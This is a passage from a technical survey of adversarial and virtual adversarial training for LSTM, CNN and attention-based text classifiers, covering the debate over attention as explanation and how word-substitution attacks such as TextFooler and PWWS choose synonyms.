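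A classifier can therefore reduce the virtual penalty to zero by giving every text the same probabilities. Only the loss on labelled texts prevents this.

### Effects on test error

These are Miyato and colleagues' IMDB results for the forward LSTM. All the models had the same pre-training, which included the unlabelled reviews, so the middle column refers only to the classification stage.

| Training | Unlabelled reviews used | Test error |
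|---|---|---|
| Baseline | no | 7.39% |
| Random noise | no | 7.20% |
| Adversarial | no | 6.21% |
| Random noise | yes | 6.78% |
| Virtual adversarial | yes | 5.91% |
| Adversarial and virtual | yes | 6.09% |

The test set has 25,000 reviews, so adversarial training classified about 295 more of them correctly than the baseline did, and random noise about 48 more. Miyato and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that, in a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to the gradient and so barely changes the loss. In the toy example, which has only six numbers, a random shift of length 0.5 would typically move the score up or down by 0.23, compared with 0.57 for the adversarial shift. An average IMDB review has 239 × 256 = 61,184 numbers, so to a first approximation a random shift has about 1/247 of the effect of an adversarial shift of the same length.

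Virtual adversarial training probably outperforms adversarial training because of the extra texts it uses. *Revisiting LSTM Networks for Semi-Supervised Text Classification via Mixed Objective Function* separates the effect of the method from that of the extra data, using a bidirectional LSTM on IMDB. With labelled reviews alone, adversarial training lowered the error from 6.43% to 5.96%, and virtual adversarial training lowered it to 5.98%. Adding unlabelled reviews reduced the virtual version's error to 5.52%, though these included the test reviews without their labels. The researchers didn't normalise the embeddings because doing so reduced accuracy in early trials. Adversarial training still helped, so the model evidently hadn't fully offset the perturbations by enlarging its embeddings.

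Miyato and colleagues found smaller gains on other datasets. On reviews of electronic products, the error fell from 6.24% to 5.61% with adversarial training and to 5.54% with virtual adversarial training. On news articles in the RCV1 collection, it fell from 7.40% to 7.12% and 7.05%, respectively.

The exception was the Rotten Tomatoes dataset of short film-review snippets. Virtual adversarial training alone raised the error there from a baseline of 17.9% to 19.1%, while adversarial training lowered it to 16.8% and the combination lowered it to 16.6%. The training data had only 9,596 labelled snippets, averaging about 20 words, and nearly eight million unlabelled product reviews. Each training step used 64 texts for the supervised loss and 512 for the virtual loss. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the virtual loss overwhelmed the supervised one, so training favoured stable predictions over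 correct ones. One would expect this weakness, because a model can satisfy the virtual loss by giving the same output for every text.

The failure doesn't seem inevitable. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, reimplemented both methods and got an error rate of 14.26% on Rotten Tomatoes with virtual adversarial training, compared with 15.84% with adversarial training and 17.36% for their baseline. Unlike Miyato and colleagues, they used performance on held-out data to decide when to stop training, and they used different batch sizes. Nobody has isolated which of these differences mattered.

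### What changed in the word vectors

Like the embeddings that Kim examined, those from language-model training place "good" and "bad" close together. Miyato and colleagues ranked each word's nearest neighbours by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two vectors. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good", at a distance of 0.361. With random noise it fell only to sixth (0.377), but it fell to 19th (0.463) after adversarial training and 21st (0.464) after virtual adversarial training. "Good" was the fourth nearest neighbour of "bad" in both the baseline and random-noise models, and the 36th under both adversarial methods.

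They also checked the 15 nearest neighbours of "great", which lay at distances of 0.159 to 0.331 in the adversarially trained models, compared with 0.244 to 0.399 in the other two. Yet "good", a much weaker word of praise, fell from third-nearest neighbour to 15th after virtual adversarial training. The training seems to have separated words by strength of sentiment as well as by whether it is positive or negative.

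Miyato and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training prevents a small change from inverting the meaning of a sentence. In the toy classifier, suppose that "dreadful" has the vector (−1.0, 0.5). As the last word, "superb" adds 1.1 to the score and "dreadful" subtracts 0.5, so their contributions differ by 1.6 while their vectors are 2 apart. On the gradient-penalty view, adversarial training favours small gradients, so it reduces the weights 0.8 and 0.6. If the weights halve, the difference in score also halves unless the two vectors move apart. A classifier therefore needs a long distance between two words' vectors if it has to separate the words sharply while reacting weakly to small shifts.

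This is evidence that the representation changed, though it covers only a few words that the researchers chose. Ordinary training can also produce this kind of separation. Fine-tuning had already moved "good" away from "bad" in Kim's convolutional classifier. In the bidirectional LSTM of *Revisiting LSTM Networks*, "bad" was the ninth nearest neighbour of "good" in the original embeddings, and ordinary training pushed it out of the top ten. Miyato and colleagues' baseline also had ordinary training on sentiment labels, yet "bad" stayed in third place. The starting vectors and the details of training evidently matter as well.

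*Revisiting LSTM Networks* also reports the nearest neighbours of "good" after training with a mixture of ordinary, adversarial, virtual adversarial and entropy losses, the last of which rewards confident predictions. They were "funny", "well-acted" and "interesting", in that order. All three predict a positive review, though they aren't synonyms of "good". Embeddings trained this way appear to group words by the label they suggest rather than by their meaning.

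None of this shows which words most affect a particular prediction. An embedding is the network's input, and the prediction also depends on how the recurrent and final layers process it. In the toy review, "slow" contributes −0.2 to the score, "but" 0.1 and "superb" 1.1. If the classifier kept its old state in full at each word instead of halving it, "slow" would contribute −0.8, four times as much. The classifier would still label the review positive, and every word would have the same neighbours.

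A word's nearest neighbours can also change while its contribution to the score stays the same. Moving "dreadful" in the direction (0.6, −0.8) changes its distance from every other word but not its contribution, because that direction is perpendicular to the weights (0.8, 0.6). Neighbour rankings and explanations can therefore change independently. Miyato and colleagues neither computed attributions nor deleted words, so their results don't show whether the LSTM came to rely on different words.

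### Regularisation rather than defence

Miyato and colleagues proposed their method only as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. The learning curves on IMDB support this use. The baseline's loss on test reviews began to rise later in training, a sign of overfitting, while virtual adversarial training kept this loss low. Adversarial training used only the labelled reviews, and the model eventually overfitted even on the task of resisting perturbations.

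"Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification" explicitly does not present its method as a defense against attackers. No text produces a perturbed embedding, and an attacker presumably has no access to the embedding layer. An attacker who can only edit words makes large changes to a few embeddings, whereas the training covers tiny shifts across the whole text.

*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) tested a variant as a defence anyway. It limited how far each word's embedding could shift, tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result. Both attacks in the paper swap words for listed substitutes. The genetic attack evolves a population of altered texts, and PWWS replaces words greedily according to their importance. The table gives accuracy on IMDB.

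| Model | Training | Unaltered text | Genetic attack | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | Embedding perturbation | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Convolutional | Embedding perturbation | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |

The protection is weak, especially for the LSTM. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by about three or four points, whereas Miyato and colleagues had seen it improve. The two results don't conflict, because Dong and colleagues chose their settings for accuracy under attack, but one shouldn't expect a single setting to both protect against attacks and improve accuracy on unaltered text.

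Dong and colleagues also point out that this training limits what the embeddings can learn. Because the perturbation is a constant, a training step on a review containing "superb" updates the vector for "superb" but not the vectors of the words an attacker might substitute for it. In their experiments, the method worked best when they froze the pre-trained embeddings. Any robustness it gave in that case must have come from the layers above, since the vectors for words like "good" and "bad" did not move.

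Dong and colleagues' own defence searches only mixtures of the word vectors of listed substitutes. With it, 79.0% of the LSTM's predictions were correct under the genetic attack. *S-GBT* (2026), which tests defences on bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional classifiers, uses their method as one of its five baselines.

### Perturbations that point towards real words

People can't read the perturbed vectors because they match no word. Sato and colleagues tried to translate them by finding, for each word in a text, the vocabulary word that lay closest to the direction of the shift from the original word. The results made little sense. In one positive review, the closest match replaced the end-of-text marker with "Analyze".

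Their remedy is to build each shift from directions that lead to real words. For every word in the text, they find the ten nearest words in the embedding space and compute the unit vector d_k pointing to each. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

$$r=\sum_{k=1}^{10}\alpha_k d_k$$

The adversary now chooses the weights α_k instead of the shift itself. It uses the same gradient step as before and rescales the weights for the whole text to a total length of ε. The direction with the largest weight makes the shift readable. In a positive review, this direction pointed from "better" towards "worse".

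Sato and colleagues expected the restriction to reduce accuracy, because it leaves the adversary at most ten of 256 dimensions per word, but the error fell slightly in most cases. The table gives test error in their own runs, where "directed" means that perturbations are restricted to the directions of real words.

| Dataset | Baseline | Adversarial | Directed adversarial | Virtual | Directed virtual |
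|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 7.05% | 6.12% | 6.08% | 5.69% | 5.66% |
| Electronics reviews | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% | 5.66% | 5.18% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% | 14.26% | 14.12% |
| RCV1 news | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% | 11.80% | 11.68% |
| DBpedia topics | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 0.91% | 0.93% |

On IMDB, the results of directed and undirected training differ by about ten reviews out of 25,000. The gains on Rotten Tomatoes and the electronics reviews are larger. On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries, directed adversarial training was slightly worse than no adversarial training. The baselines for RCV1 and DBpedia were weak because the researchers lacked the resources for large-scale pre-training.

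Sato and colleagues also turned shifts into actual texts by finding the word with the largest shift in a review and replacing it with the word it had shifted toward. Replacing "this" with "that" in a complaint about "this sorry movie" flipped the trained model's prediction from negative to positive. The edited review is an adversarial example that exposes a fault in the model even after adversarial training. The paper presents a few typical cases but doesn't report how often such replacements change the prediction.

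Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, object that the weights in Sato and colleagues' method can take any sign, so the adversary can also move a word away from its neighbours. If "superb" in the toy classifier has two neighbours, "dreadful" at (−1.0, 0.5) and "excellent" at (1.0, 0.9), the directions towards them are (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The gradient step gives these directions weights in the ratio 0.8 to −0.6, towards "dreadful" and away from "excellent", and the resulting shift points in the same direction as the unrestricted one. The directions to the two neighbours span the plane, so the restriction rules out no shifts here. In 256 dimensions it rules out a great many, but a shift can still combine ten movements, some of them away from neighbours, and naming only the largest describes the shift incompletely.

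Barham and Feizi therefore allow each word to move towards only one neighbour. They compute the unrestricted shift, find the neighbour whose direction matches it best and keep only the part of the shift in that direction. They then cancel the smaller shifts, which in their preferred setting leaves three quarters of the words unchanged, although one passage of their paper reverses these proportions. In the toy review, only "superb" would move, by 0.35 towards "dreadful", and the score would fall by 0.28 instead of 0.57. The constrained method needs a larger step to have the same effect, and they used ε = 25, compared with 5 for the unrestricted method and 15 for that of Sato and colleagues.

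They used perplexity to measure how natural the perturbed reviews were. Perplexity is higher the worse a language model predicts each word. They ran all three methods on IMDB with a forward LSTM.

| Perturbation | Perplexity | Increase over original text | Classifier's test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117.93 | 0 | 7.31% |
| Unrestricted | 122.53 | 4.60 | 6.42% |
| Towards ten or more neighbours (Sato and colleagues' method) | 123.86 | 5.93 | 6.42% |
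| Towards one neighbour, few words | 119.02 | 1.09 | 6.46% |

Barham and Feizi's method raises perplexity about a quarter as much as unrestricted shifts do. Since it also moves about a quarter of the words, the improvement may come largely from leaving the other words unchanged. The classifiers' errors are effectively equal, especially since Barham and Feizi ran each evaluation at least five times and kept the best result.

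Barham and Feizi conclude that more realistic adversarial examples regularise better. The errors in the table don't support this, because the most natural perturbations gave the highest error of the three. They also cite the finding that, within their own method, leaving more words untouched improved accuracy. Sato and colleagues had less success with a single direction. Using only the best direction for each word gave an error of 6.64% on IMDB, little better than the 6.74% from random noise. Barham and Feizi's larger step might account for the difference, but neither pair of experiments varied the step size and the number of directions separately.

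### Readable perturbations and explainable models

Both papers have "interpretable" in their titles, where it describes the perturbations. A reader can see that the adversary pushed "better" towards "worse", which gives a rough account of what the classifier is sensitive to and can reveal faults such as its reaction to "that". This doesn't show that training on these perturbations made the classifier easier to explain. One can compute the same kind of readable shift for any network with word embeddings, even one never trained adversarially, because the calculation needs only the network's gradient and a list of neighbouring words.

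Describing a perturbation as a word replacement also makes the shift sound larger than it was. Barham and Feizi note that, at the best settings of all three methods, most perturbed vectors still lie closer to the original word than to any other. In the toy example, the network learns to keep its answer when "superb" has moved 17% of the way to "dreadful". It is never trained on "dreadful" in that position with a positive label, which would be wrong because a complete replacement reverses the correct label. So "replace 'better' with 'worse'" describes only the direction of the shift and doesn't show how the classifier would treat the edited sentence. Sato and colleagues had to make the replacements and run the classifier again to find that out.

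When used as explanations, the shifts have the same weaknesses as the plain gradients they come from. Restricting the directions adds another distortion, since a word can get a small shift just because none of its neighbours lies in a harmful direction. A classifier might depend heavily on "superb", but if all the listed neighbours were equally strong words of praise, the readable perturbation would barely shift it.

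Neither paper compares attributions for classifiers trained with and without its method, so neither shows whether its method makes a classifier easier to explain. Researchers have also applied the gradient step to attention weights rather than embeddings. Attention weights already assign a number to every word.

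## Adversarial training of attention weights in recurrent classifiers

An attention layer gives each position in a text a weight, and researchers often display these weights as a heat map of the words behind a prediction. A bidirectional LSTM first produces a hidden state h_t at each word, which summarises the word and its surroundings. A small network turns each state into an attention score ã_t, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights a_t that sum to one:

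$$\tilde a_t=c^\top\tanh(Wh_t+b),\qquad a_t=\frac{e^{\tilde a_t}}{\sum_k e^{\tilde a_k}},\qquad h_a=\sum_t a_t h_t$$

The model learns the parameters W, b and c. The final layer receives only the weighted sum h_a, so it seems natural to read a large weight as a sign of an important word.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. To test agreement, they used Kendall's tau to compare the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word. Tau runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two lists put pairs of words in the same order. The table gives the average tau for texts of each of the two classes.

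| Dataset | Bidirectional LSTM | Encoder without recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film-review sentences) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.61, 0.60 |
| IMDB | 0.44, 0.43 | 0.67, 0.68 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.07, 0.21 | 0.79, 0.75 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.36, 0.42 | 0.78, 0.76 |

Agreement is much higher in the encoder without recurrence, where each state depends only on its own word. This suggests that mixing information between words causes much of the disagreement. In an LSTM, for example, the attention weight at "superb" applies to a state that summarizes the surrounding text.

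To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Moving the attention to other words, most of all "was", gave practically the same output, and shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. The main exception was diabetes detection in hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling did change the output for patients the model classed as diabetic, probably because a few words determine the classification.

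Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that a model's attention weights depend on its other parameters. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately for each text, and hadn't shown that any trained model would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained entire models to match the original model's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDB, one such model had an F1 score (a measure that balances missed positives against false ones) of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, out of a maximum of about 0.69. A trained model can therefore produce alternative weights, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that attention is harder to change than the hand-altered weights had suggested.

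Wiegreffe and Pinter then used the attention weights to guide a simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On IMDB, this network scored 0.905 with the original LSTM's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different attention weights. The original weights evidently contain information about which words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter also object that an explanation needn't be the only possible one. However, they accept the results on agreement with gradients and advise caution to anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

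In their simplest test, they fixed all the attention weights to be equal. F1 fell from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST, from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They commented that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the two news datasets.

Later work has supported both sides. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) found that attention weights share a lot of information with the hidden states, and recommended bidirectional LSTMs with this kind of attention for building explainable models. However, this finding relates attention to hidden states rather than to the words themselves. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment by Serrano and Smith,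 who removed words in order of importance until the prediction flipped. Ranking words by attention combined with its gradient worked better than using attention alone.

### Shifting the scores before the softmax

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, treated Jain and Wallace's findings as a weakness that adversarial training might repair. They use the same gradient step that Miyato and colleagues applied to word embeddings, but the adversary shifts the attention scores:

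$$r=\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\qquad\text{where}\qquad g=\nabla_{\tilde a}L$$

As with embeddings, training minimises the sum of the losses with and without the shift. Because the shift comes before the softmax, the altered weights are still positive and sum to one.

A toy classifier shows how a model can adapt to this. Suppose that, for the positive review "slow but superb", the final layer would give −3 from the state at "slow" alone, 0 from the state at "but" and 2 from the state at "superb". The review's score z is the average of these three values, weighted by attention, and the classifier calls the review positive if z is above zero. Writing z_t for the value at word t, the effect of a small change in an attention score is

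$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \tilde a_t}=a_t\,(z_t-z)$$

The adversary therefore moves attention from words that support the correct label more than average to the other words. With ε = 1, its effect depends on how far apart the attention scores were initially.

| Attention scores (slow, but, superb) | Weights | z | Weights after the shift | z after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45, 0.26, 0.30 | −0.74 |
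| 0, 0, 3 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.91 | 1.68 | 0.15, 0.10, 0.75 | 1.06 |

Tripling the attention scores keeps the words in the same order of attention and makes the prediction less sensitive to perturbations of the scores. Miyato and colleagues had to normalise the embeddings because their model could otherwise have reduced the effect of perturbations by enlarging them. Kitada and Iyatomi's formulas include no such step for attention scores, and the only restraint they mention is a weak general penalty on large parameters. A model can therefore become more robust just by enlarging its scores, which concentrates attention on fewer words.

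Adversarial training can also make the hidden states more alike, which is possible in an LSTM because every state can carry evidence from the whole text. If all three states in the toy classifier gave a value of 1, z would be 1 whatever the weights were. The classifier would be perfectly robust to changes in attention, but its attention weights would have no effect on the prediction. Jain and Wallace had complained about this situation. They wanted predictions to change when attention changes, whereas adversarial training rewards a model for keeping its prediction.

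### The variant built from score differences

Kitada and Iyatomi's second method, which they call interpretable, borrows its form from Sato and colleagues' perturbations towards real words. For each word t, it lists the differences between that word's attention score and the score of every word in the sentence, and scales the list to length one:

$$\tilde d_t=\frac{d_t}{\|d_t\|_2}\quad\text{where}\quad d_{t,k}=\tilde a_t-\tilde a_k,\qquad r_t=\alpha_t\cdot\tilde d_t$$

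The adversary chooses the weights α_t with a gradient step of total length ε. Kitada and Iyatomi argue that the scaling magnifies small differences. If a model attends almost equally to every word, these differences can still produce an effective perturbation, and the model has to learn clearer attention to overcome it. If attention is already clear, the scaling changes little.

The formulas don't bear this out. The gradient of the loss with respect to α_t is g_t times d̃_t, where g_t is the same gradient as in the plain method. Since every d̃_t has length one, a step of total length ε, starting from zero, gives

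$$r_t=\epsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\|g\|_2}\,(\tilde d_t\cdot\tilde d_t)=\epsilon\,\frac{g_t}{\|g\|_2}$$

This is the same as the plain perturbation, unless all the scores are equal, in which case d̃_t is undefined. Restricting the direction of a shift has an effect on an embedding because it has hundreds of dimensions, but an attention score is a single number that can only go up or down.

Both methods create the same incentive to enlarge the scores, which is a better explanation for sharper attention. In Kitada and Iyatomi's heat maps for SST, the plain method concentrated attention more than the difference-based one. If their code follows the formulas, any gap between the two methods' results must come from the choice of ε or from chance.

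### Results on ten datasets

Kitada and Iyatomi tested both methods on a bidirectional LSTM with Jain and Wallace's design. The ten datasets were the four in the table above, four for question answering, and two for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the methods with ordinary training, both kinds of embedding perturbation, and random noise added to the attention scores. They chose ε for each method using held-out data.

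Agreement here is Pearson's correlation between attention weights and gradients, where 1 means that one list rises in exact proportion to the other. Each cell below gives F1 in per cent, then this correlation.

| Training | IMDB | SST | AG News | 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.77 / 0.788 | 79.27 / 0.652 | 95.27 / 0.822 | 95.05 / 0.891 |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.65 / 0.838 | 79.61 / 0.647 | 95.59 / 0.813 | 95.11 / 0.892 |
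| Embedding, towards real words | 89.64 / 0.839 | 79.57 / 0.643 | 95.62 / 0.809 | 95.14 / 0.893 |
| Random noise on attention | 89.79 / 0.628 | 81.90 / 0.531 | 96.08 / 0.792 | 96.09 / 0.883 |
| Attention, plain | 90.00 / 0.819 | 81.72 / 0.852 | 96.12 / 0.835 | 96.69 / 0.868 |
| Attention, difference-based | 90.21 / 0.861 | 82.20 / 0.876 | 96.19 / 0.891 | 96.58 / 0.897 |

The difference-based method had the highest correlation on all ten datasets and the best or joint-best task score on all except 20 Newsgroups. But random noise produced roughly 70% to 90% of its improvement in F1 on these four datasets, and on SST it did slightly better than the plain adversarial method. The benefit to accuracy seems to come mostly from disturbing attention at all, and much less from disturbing it in the worst direction.

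Random noise lowered the correlation between attention and gradients on all four classification datasets, while the difference-based method raised it by 0.224 on SST, 0.073 on IMDB, 0.069 on AG News and a negligible 0.006 on 20 Newsgroups. A model can evidently become more accurate while its attention and gradients become less correlated. Kitada and Iyatomi suggest that random noise smooths the gradient around each training text.

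The plain method was less consistent. It lowered the correlation on 20 Newsgroups and gave a lower correlation than embedding perturbation on five of the ten datasets. The largest gap between the plain and difference-based methods was 0.078, on one of the question-answering tasks. If the two are the same method, that gap roughly indicates how much these figures vary for unrelated reasons. The results include no measure of spread across repeated runs.

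The task score changed most on a question-answering task that requires the model to combine two facts. Accuracy rose from 45.10% to 85.40%, and the correlation rose from 0.459 to 0.710. Here too, random noise gave most of the improvement in accuracy, raising it to 80.60%, and embedding perturbation raised it to 79.50%.

Kitada and Iyatomi also did 100 training runs with ε chosen at random between 0 and 30. Scores on held-out data fell as ε grew when they perturbed embeddings, but hardly changed when they perturbed attention. They point out that ε doesn't mean the same thing for embeddings and attention scores, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. On SST, where sentences average 18 words, ε = 30 allows a typical shift of about 7 per attention score, enough to multiply a word's weight relative to an unshifted word by more than a thousand. A model that stays accurate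 after such training probably has very large gaps between its scores, or hardly depends on its attention weights. The second explanation is plausible for SST, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's model scored nearly as well there with equal weights.

### Unlabelled text and human-marked words

Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed the need for labels by applying virtual adversarial training to the attention scores. They added 50,000 sentences from a large general text collection for SST, 150,000 for IMDB and 250,000 for AG News. The next table again gives F1 followed by correlation, for the difference-based method and its embedding counterpart.

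| Training | SST | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, labelled texts only | 82.20 / 0.876 | 90.21 / 0.861 | 96.19 / 0.903 |
| Embedding, with unlabelled texts | 83.07 / 0.781 | 92.30 / 0.859 | 96.17 / 0.893 |
| Attention, with unlabelled texts | 83.22 / 0.901 | 92.56 / 0.883 | 96.48 / 0.907 |

Unlabelled text improved the attention method's F1 by 2.35 points on IMDB, 1.02 on SST and 0.29 on AG News. When both methods used unlabelled text, perturbing attention instead of embeddings improved F1 by at most about 0.3 points. Kitada and Iyatomi state that virtual adversarial training does as well as ordinary adversarial training when both use only labelled text, but their tables include no results for that comparison.

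Choosing unlabelled sentences similar to the labelled ones barely changed F1 on SST, from 83.22 to 83.26, but raised the correlation from 0.901 to 0.941. Random noise also affected agreement and accuracy differently.

The two papers report different correlations for the ordinary model on SST, 0.652 in the first and 0.852 in the second, although their baselines for IMDB and AG News are the same. If 0.652 is right, adversarial training of attention greatly increased the correlation on SST. If 0.852 is right, the plain method had no effect, since its correlation was also 0.852, and the difference-based method improved the correlation by only 0.024. The largest gain among the four classification datasets therefore depends on a figure that may be a misprint in one of the papers.

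The second paper also compares attention with words that people had marked as reasons for the labels of film reviews. One measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen marked word gets more attention than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Guessing would give 0.5. The ordinary model scored 0.563. The difference-based version of virtual adversarial training scored 0.582 when applied to embeddings and 0.651 when applied to attention.

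This is better evidence of a real change than the correlations are. Within a single text, the measure depends only on the order of the weights, so enlarging all the attention scores couldn't improve it. Training must have changed which positions got the most attention, bringing the model's attention closer to human reasons.

The agreement was still weak. When the researchers used attention to select words, the overlap with the marked words gave an F1 of 0.128, compared with 0.097 for the ordinary model. A transformer-based system that had learned from human-marked words scored 0.145. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

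### Agreement between attention and gradients

Kitada and Iyatomi treat a higher correlation between attention weights and gradients as greater interpretability, but the result depends heavily on the choice of correlation coefficient. On 20 Newsgroups, Jain and Wallace found a Kendall's tau of 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other, whereas Kitada and Iyatomi report a Pearson correlation of 0.891 for the same design before any adversarial training. Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, including the many words with almost no weight. Kitada and Iyatomi avoided it because the order of such words is mostly noise. Pearson's correlation depends mainly on the largest values, so it can be high whenever attention and gradients peak at the same word.

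Sharper attention can by itself raise Pearson's correlation between attention weights and gradient importance. Suppose that each state in the toy classifier depends only on its own word, and that its value is linear in that word's embedding. The gradient importance of a word is then its attention weight times the size of its value, which is 3 for "slow", 0 for "but" and 2 for "superb". With attention scores of 0, 0 and 1, the importances are 0.64, 0 and 1.15, and their correlation with the weights is 0.83. Tripling the scores changes the importances to 0.14, 0 and 1.82 and raises the correlation to 0.998. The values are unchanged, and the weights and importances each keep the same order, so a rank correlation would not improve.

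Attention weights and gradients can also agree while both give a low value to a word that decides the prediction. Jain and Wallace stopped gradients from passing through the attention layer, so their measure leaves out any effect that a word has on the attention weights. Kitada and Iyatomi say that their measure follows Jain and Wallace's. Suppose that "superb" gets its attention score of 3 only because "but" comes before it, and would otherwise get 0. Deleting "but" would leave equal weights on "slow" and "superb", and z would fall from 1.68 to −0.5. The correlation between the two measures is still 0.998, even though "but" decides whether the review is classified as positive and has an attention weight of 0.05 and a gradient importance of 0.

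In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) question whether any attribution method can serve as the standard for judging another. They compared attention with LIME, integrated gradients and three other methods, and found that, with some exceptions, attention didn't correlate strongly with any of them. On a small transformer, the established methods often disagreed with each other too. For SST-2, the average Kendall's tau between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.29. Correlation with one of these methods, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how well attention explains a model's predictions.

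Kitada and Iyatomi could have tested more directly whether predictions still depended on the attention weights, by shuffling the weights of their trained models or by fixing the weights to be equal, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did. Neither of Kitada and Iyatomi's two papers cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, although Kitada's later thesis, *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), discusses it. They could also have deleted the words with the most attention and checked whether the prediction changed. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which defends attention as one explanation among several, tests its own model by removing the sentences with the highest attention scores.

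## Training convolutional and recurrent classifiers on word substitutions

An attacker can normally change only the text, not the classifier's embeddings or attention scores. Training against such an attacker requires a search over actual words that is fast enough to repeat for thousands of training texts. Early searches were too slow for this. Researchers who trained classifiers on the output of these searches reported either no benefit or a modest one.

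### How the attacks choose and replace words

Most word-substitution attacks rank the words of a text by their importance to the classifier. They then replace the top-ranked words with synonyms that preserve the meaning and grammar, and stop when the predicted label changes. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a typical attack of this kind that needs only the classifier's output probabilities.

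Suppose that a classifier adds 2.0 for "superb" and 0.5 for "acting", subtracts 1.0 for "slow" and turns the total z into a probability of "positive", 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The review "slow plot but superb acting" has a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. TextFooler scores each word by how far the probability of the correct label falls when that word is deleted. Deleting "acting" lowers the probability to 0.73, and deleting "superb" lowers it to 0.38. Because the second deletion also flips the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the wrong label's probability to the score for "superb". It never replaces very common words such as "the" and "when".

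The attack then takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbours of "superb" in an embedding space that other researchers had adjusted to keep antonyms apart. It keeps only those that are the same part of speech and that, according to a separate model, leave the meaning of the sentence similar enough. Suppose that "excellent" (worth 1.2) and "splendid" (worth 0.6) remain. Neither flips the label, so the attack keeps "splendid", which lowers the probability more, to 0.52. It then replaces "acting" with "performance", worth 0.2. This brings the total to −0.2, so the classifier labels "slow plot but splendid performance" negative.

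The ranking in the first step is a word-deletion explanation, so the attack also tests whether that explanation finds words the model depends on. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a pre-trained transformer, with randomly chosen words in place of the top-ranked ones, keeping the share of altered words the same. BERT's accuracy on short film reviews after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3%, so deletion scores evidently find words the model depends on.

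However, an important word may have no harmful synonym. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) account for this in PWWS, the method they present in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. For each word, they find the dictionary synonym that most lowers the probability of the correct label. They multiply this drop by a weight that depends on the word's importance, which they measure by replacing the word with an unknown-word symbol. The table compares three replacement orders on IMDB.

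| Order of replacement | CNN: accuracy | CNN: words replaced | Bidirectional LSTM: accuracy | Bidirectional LSTM: words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.55% | none | 84.86% | none |
| As the words occur in the text | 10.00% | 15.06% | 3.57% | 4.34% |
| By importance | 9.64% | 14.38% | 3.93% | 4.68% |
| By importance and effect of the synonym | 5.50% | 3.81% | 2.00% | 3.38% |

Ordering the words by importance alone worked barely better than going from left to right, and slightly worse for the LSTM. This suggests that an explanation that correctly identifies the important words may be a poor guide to which replacements will fool the classifier. The finding is consistent with Jin and colleagues' result, because they fixed the number of replacements, while these attacks could continue until the label changed.

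Ordinary convolutional and recurrent classifiers have almost no resistance to word substitutions. TextFooler reduced a CNN's accuracy on IMDB from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing 3.5% of the words, and an LSTM's from 89.8% to 0.3% by changing 5.1%.

These results depend on which edits the attacker may make. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a convolutional classifier of Kim's design with one or two replacements per film-review sentence and a stricter similarity threshold. They fooled it on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. TextFooler, which typically changed about three words in a 20-word review, cut a similar classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 78.0% to 2.8%.

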